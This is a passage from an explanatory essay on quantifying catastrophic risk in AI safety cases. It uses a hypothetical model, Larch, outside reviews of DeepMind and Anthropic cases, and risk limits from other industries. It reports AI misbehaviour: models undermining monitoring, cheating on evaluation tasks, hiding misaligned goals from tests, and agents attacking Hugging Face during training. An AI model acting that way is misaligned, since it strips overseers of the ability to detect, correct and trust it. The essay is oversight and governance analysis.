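The IPCC's guidance for authors offers a compromise, in which the format of an estimate depends on how much they know. They might give only the direction of a change, an order of magnitude or a range, and they state probabilities or a full distribution only when the evidence supports them. Anthropic's "higher than for previous models" gives a direction, which could be reasonable if the company knew no more than that. For Larch, the developer might give a distribution for the safeguards it has tested, a range for the total, and at most an order of magnitude for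 unlisted hazards.

### Larch's total under changed assumptions

The table brings together the calculations for Larch. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Yearly total, in 10,000 | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards, three listed hazards, sound argument | 3 | The 1% yearly chance of each dangerous event |
| Shared causes: 5% of attacks weaken both safeguards | 13 | The 5% |
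| Shared causes, worst case: both safeguards always fail together | 30 | Each safeguard's 10% failure rate |
| Interaction: a 2% yearly chance that Larch undermines monitoring | 5 | The 2% |
| Unlisted hazards: a quarter of dangerous events, with safeguards failing against 10% | 13 | Both figures |
| Faulty argument: 5% doubt, and a 1% yearly risk if it is wrong | 8 | The 1% risk if it is wrong |

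An executive who saw only "3 in 10,000" would probably take it for a central estimate. The table shows that it is nearer the bottom of the range, since every change to the argument's structure raises it. The true risk could still be lower. If dangerous events were a third as common as the developer thinks, the estimate in the first row would fall to 1 in 10,000.

The rows also show where more work could affect the decision. With a limit of 10 in 10,000, Larch would pass in the rows for the interaction and the faulty argument but fail in the rows for shared causes and unlisted hazards. The developer should therefore spend its time on joint tests of the safeguards and on the exercise with hidden pathways. A better estimate of how often Larch undermines the monitoring would matter less, unless the 2% is far too low.

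The developer should not treat each row as a multiplier. Shared causes raise the total from 3 to 13 in 10,000, a factor of about 4.4, and the interaction raises it from 3 to 5, a factor of about 1.7. Multiplying 3 by both factors gives 22 in 10,000, but the combined total is 15, because the interaction adds about 2 in 10,000 with or without shared causes. Multiplying 3 by the factors for all four adjustments, using the total of 13 for shared causes, would give about 246 in 10,000.

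Unlisted hazards can be added, because they involve other dangerous events. They contribute about 10 in 10,000, which brings the total to 25. Keeping the 5% doubt about the argument would raise it to about 29:

$$0.95 \times 25 + 0.05 \times 100 \approx 29.$$

That probably counts some risk twice. Part of the original doubt was that the safeguards might share a weakness or that the list might be incomplete, and the 25 already includes both. After adding them, the developer should reconsider how much doubt remains. If 2% remains, the total would be 26.5, so the exact amount of doubt has little effect here.

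### The minimum a report should state

A reader needs seven pieces of information to interpret an estimate or compare it with the next one. For Larch, they would fit in a short table.

| Item | Entry for Larch |
|---|---|
| Event | At least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses that would not have happened without Larch |
| Period | The 12 months after release |
| Systems covered | The release version, its present tools and safeguards, and its use inside the company |
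| Method | Event rates multiplied by safeguard failure rates and added over three hazards, with allowances for interaction and unlisted hazards |
| Range | 3 to 30 in 10,000 for listed hazards, depending on shared failures; about 25 with shared causes, interaction and unlisted hazards together |
| Main dependencies | All three hazards rely on monitoring, and the same company built both safeguards |
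| What would change it | Results of joint tests, evidence of damaged monitoring, a new tool or a new kind of incident |

Anthropic's reports already include some of this. They name the main models and describe the harm, and the April update has a section on observations that could change the assessment. The clearest omission is a numerical range for the rating.

The last row is more useful if the developer fills it in with specific results before the tests begin. thezvi asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind in its cyber and biology assessments, and cannot find an answer. Larch's developer could commit to raising its reported estimate for the listed hazards from 3 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000 if more than 25 of 1,000 test attacks beat both safeguards. That threshold lies between the 10 expected if the safeguards fail independently and the 44 expected in the hidden-state model.

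## Reviewing the estimate and deciding whether it is acceptable

Larch's developer reported a yearly risk of 3 to 30 in 10,000 for its listed hazards, and about 25 in 10,000 with allowances for shared causes, interaction and unlisted hazards. Before the release, someone who did not write the safety case should check it. Someone with the authority to decide must then judge whether that risk is acceptable.

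### What a reviewer checks

| Item | Question about Larch |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which decision does the case support, and does it cover use inside the company? |
| Definition of harm | Why does severe harm start at 1,000 deaths and not at 100? |
| System model | Does "Larch" mean the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and monitoring? |
| Pathways | Can the reviewer find a route to harm that the register omits? |
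| Evidence | Would the test results have looked different if the safeguards were weak? |
| Defeaters | Which specific doubts has the developer left unanswered? |
| Residual doubt | How much risk comes from those doubts, and who accepted it? |

A serious gap near the top of the table can make the later checks pointless. For example, if the developer has not defined the harm, nobody can judge whether 3 in 10,000 is a good estimate of its probability.

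*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers look for pathways and judge the residual risk themselves before they read the developer's answers. Otherwise they tend to think of the same pathways as the developer, much as experts in a group shift their estimates towards the first number they hear.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

The six reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case each spent about one day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents, so they could not see any unpublished risk assessments. Each reviewer first read the case alone. The team then modelled the system, developed four pathways to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are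 structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment.

The reviewers found that the case never defined "severe harm". In other work, the company had written that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees on a definition, the company must at least state what scale of harm its case covers. The scope was also unclear, because "internal deployment" could mean deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search and Android.

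The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the stealth of a top human on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that the same was true in real use. They gave these judgements in words because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters but expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that DeepMind considered the remaining risk acceptable, but they found no estimate of that risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable. They concluded that nobody could accept the risk while the defeaters remained unresolved. Taken literally, this would block any release with an unresolved doubt. Their general recommendation is less strict and allows a doubt to remain if the developer has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk from it.

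According to one counter-case, tests of a finished model cannot justify deployment without evidence about how the company works and how it built the model. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft, which are safe because engineers reduced the dangers throughout development, not merely because the aircraft did not crash in tests.

The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, although the case may have been only a research exercise. They said the gaps in the case reflected the state of the field. Their findings therefore show what a decision-maker would still have needed, but not that Gemini was dangerous.

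### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's reports

METR had much better access to Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which drew on an unredacted copy of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also agreed that five of the eight pathways contributed little risk, and mostly agreed about the other three. But it was "uncertain" about one of the four general claims behind the rating, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model might recognise those tests as artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour that they had missed. It had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks,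 compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had not checked both models in the same way. The evidence on the model's abilities was thin too, since five of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey had changed their answers to "no" after the company followed up.

METR accepted the rating partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations", and it would have been less confident without this evidence. A few quiet weeks provide almost no direct evidence about the rate of catastrophes, since even with a yearly risk of 10%, there would be a 99% chance of getting through four weeks safely. They are better evidence about the model's abilities, because users would probably have noticed and publicised a dramatic advance. However, a developer doesn't have this evidence when it decides whether to release a model. The evidence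 also covers only the incidents that somebody noticed, which did not yet include the January attack by an early version of the model.

The private answers sometimes raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR that one experiment on covert sabotage had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR then worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more about undetected errors in the other experiments.

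Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had traced misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, although it could also arise in other stages of training. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but METR changed only the wording of one minor point, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

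METR was more critical of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's company-wide report of February 2026. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had that chapter's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field. METR also prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to make matching changes to the public report.

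Both reviews support Anthropic's ratings more than its arguments for them. Similarly, a reviewer might agree that Larch's risk is around 3 in 10,000 without believing that each safeguard fails 10% of the time. The developer then could not use the 10% figure to predict what would happen if it removed a safeguard.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so every safety case depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Other industries have quantified the level of risk they accept.

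In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risks into three bands. A risk above the upper limit is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. For a member of the public, that limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from the activity each year, and a risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the upper limit is 1 in 5,000 a year, or 2 in 10,000. Larch's lowest total, 3 in 10,000, exceeds that limit.

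Britain's nuclear regulator is stricter. It looks for a total yearly probability below 1 in 100,000 for accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people, and its objective is 1 in 10 million. Larch's lowest total is 30 times the 1 in 100,000 figure.

Between the upper and lower limits, a developer must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means the developer must adopt a further safeguard unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Barring Larch from working on the monitoring software would cut the total risk by about 1.8 in 10,000 a year. If a catastrophe killed 1,000 people, that would prevent an average of 0.18 deaths a year, worth $1.8 million at $10 million a death. If the regulator considered a cost grossly disproportionate once it exceeded ten times the benefit, the developer would have to adopt the measure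 at any yearly cost up to $18 million, even if Larch was already below the upper limit.

Aviation regulators derived their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours by dividing a total among possible failures. Records suggested that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one serious accident per 10 million hours from all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each one a hundredth of the total.

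Larch's developer could divide a limit in the same way. If the limit were 10 in 10,000, the developer might reserve 4 for unlisted hazards and allow 2 for each of the three listed ones. Splitting a failing hazard into several rows would no longer get it accepted, because the developer would have to split the allowance too.

### Thresholds proposed for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished risk thresholds, such as a maximum probability of a given harm, from capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. They thought risk thresholds were better in principle but that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide releases. They therefore recommended that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management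 Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues, also starts from a tolerable level of risk and derives capability levels and required safeguards from it.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI capabilities may surpass people's. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor the model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from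 step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values. Perplexity does not measure harm, so a perplexity limit would still need a separate argument that models below the limit are safe enough.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A limit can apply to a model's absolute risk, which is all the harm it contributes to, or to its marginal risk, which is only the harm it adds to what would happen anyway. In the pathogen pathway, people who would have succeeded without Larch contribute a risk of 20 in 10,000 a year, and Larch adds 1 in 10,000. If the developer had to keep the world's total risk below 10 in 10,000, it would fail even if it never released Larch.

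The main argument for using marginal risk is that if refusing to release a model would prevent no harm, the refusal has drawbacks and no safety benefit. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk from the models already available. Every release would meet a marginal limit of 2 in 10,000, although together they would raise the risk by 5 in 10,000.

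A fixed baseline prevents this drift. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical and biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 does not change that comparison. But a fixed baseline can't show how much harm one developer would prevent by holding its model back, so a decision-maker also needs a comparison with the tools available now.

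### Larch against a limit of 10 in 10,000

Suppose Larch's developer committed in advance to a limit of 10 in 10,000 a year for the model's added risk. The total is 3 in 10,000 if Larch's safeguards fail independently, which is within the limit, and 13 in 10,000 if 5% of attacks weaken both, which is over it. The total reaches the limit when about 3.5% of attacks weaken both safeguards. It is about 9 in 10,000 at 3% and about 11 at 4%, and nobody could guess the share accurately enough to distinguish the two.

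The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. A reviewer who presumes that Larch is unsafe would reject it, because the developer has not shown that the total is below 10. An executive who wants to release Larch unless somebody shows it is dangerous could point to the figure of 3. If the developer tested the safeguards jointly and, for each hazard, no more than about 23 of 1,000 representative attacks beat both, it could be 95% confident that the listed total is below the limit.

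Even with a good test result, Larch might fail, because the developer's allowance for unlisted hazards is about 10 in 10,000, which uses up the whole limit. The developer must therefore state in advance whether the limit covers unlisted hazards. Otherwise, it could exclude them after seeing that Larch would fail.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include large-scale harms to public health and safety. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

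The Code does not set a maximum probability. Each developer writes its own acceptance criteria, usually as tiers of capability, and must justify them. It must add a safety margin in case its assessment is wrong, the model later improves or people get around its safeguards. It must then decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. If not, it may not proceed until it has taken further measures and repeated the assessment. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

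The Code requires developers to judge the overall risk, which involves combining the separate risks, but it doesn't prescribe a method for doing so. OpenAI's framework describes reviewing the tiers for each category of risk but not calculating a total. The company estimates probability and severity for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but is still developing an approach for harmful manipulation, so a numerical total would cover only three of the four risks.

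OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is an example of a safety margin. Its definition of systemic risks includes harms that kill more than 50 people in one incident. The Health and Safety Executive set its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents of nearly the same size, but OpenAI's framework gives no corresponding probability.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

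In the September 2026 guidelines that introduced its "aspirational north star", OpenAI proposed applying safety cases earlier, to reinforcement learning runs. A model can cause harm during training, as agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a review just before release would come too late to prevent it.

The documents would cover three layers of protection: training that does not reward misbehaviour, containment, and live monitoring. The Indian Express describes some of the specific measures. For example, the developer would keep unalterable records of agents' actions. Automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training would not teach it to disguise that reasoning. If nobody responded to a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

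*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review in more detail. A team member who did not write the safety case writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and independently assessing the risk. The training team must reply. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company must be ready to pause every affected run if somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate it.

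In the dissent, someone with a duty to find defeaters searches for them. DeepMind's reviewers had to do this from outside. The veto determines who can stop a run, but the three leaders also need to know how much risk should lead them to veto. For Larch, one leader might veto at 13 in 10,000 and another only at 30 in 10,000.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines far better than existing practice but insufficient for a sufficiently advanced AI system. They have a heading on "residual risk completeness", and he worries about their reliance on lists. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, because the three leaders all come from one level of management.

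When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

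### Who accepts the risk

At OpenAI, senior leaders can approve or stop a training run, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees safety decisions. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for European purposes. Everyone in these roles works for or helps govern OpenAI, but most of the people whom a pathogen or a power failure would kill have no connection with the company and never agreed to the risk.

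Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, objects to the assumption that training must go ahead and that developers need only minimise the incidents. He thinks developers should first guarantee that they will not interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is their problem. thezvi would accept some expected damage if the company could comfortably pay for it and did so, but he thinks potentially catastrophic damage is very different.

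Compensation has limits, as Larch's case shows. If every catastrophe cost $1 billion, a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000 would mean an average loss of $300,000 a year, which the developer could easily insure against. But no payment can compensate people who die in an outbreak, and no company could pay for the largest losses.

In Britain, an independent regulator must license a nuclear site and can refuse permission to operate, even though the operator knows most about the plant and writes its own safety case. AI developers can argue that somebody has to decide and that they, too, know most about their models. The European Code leaves the initial decision with them, although the AI Office can investigate and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model.

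OpenAI has argued that some of these decisions belong to the public. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI's November proposal also left society to decide how far AI should surpass people, but InfoCom notes that it did not settle how to enforce the limits or what role governments would have. For Larch, a public body could set the limit of 10 in 10,000 and decide whether it covers unlisted hazards, but the developer would still have to show that its model meets the limit.
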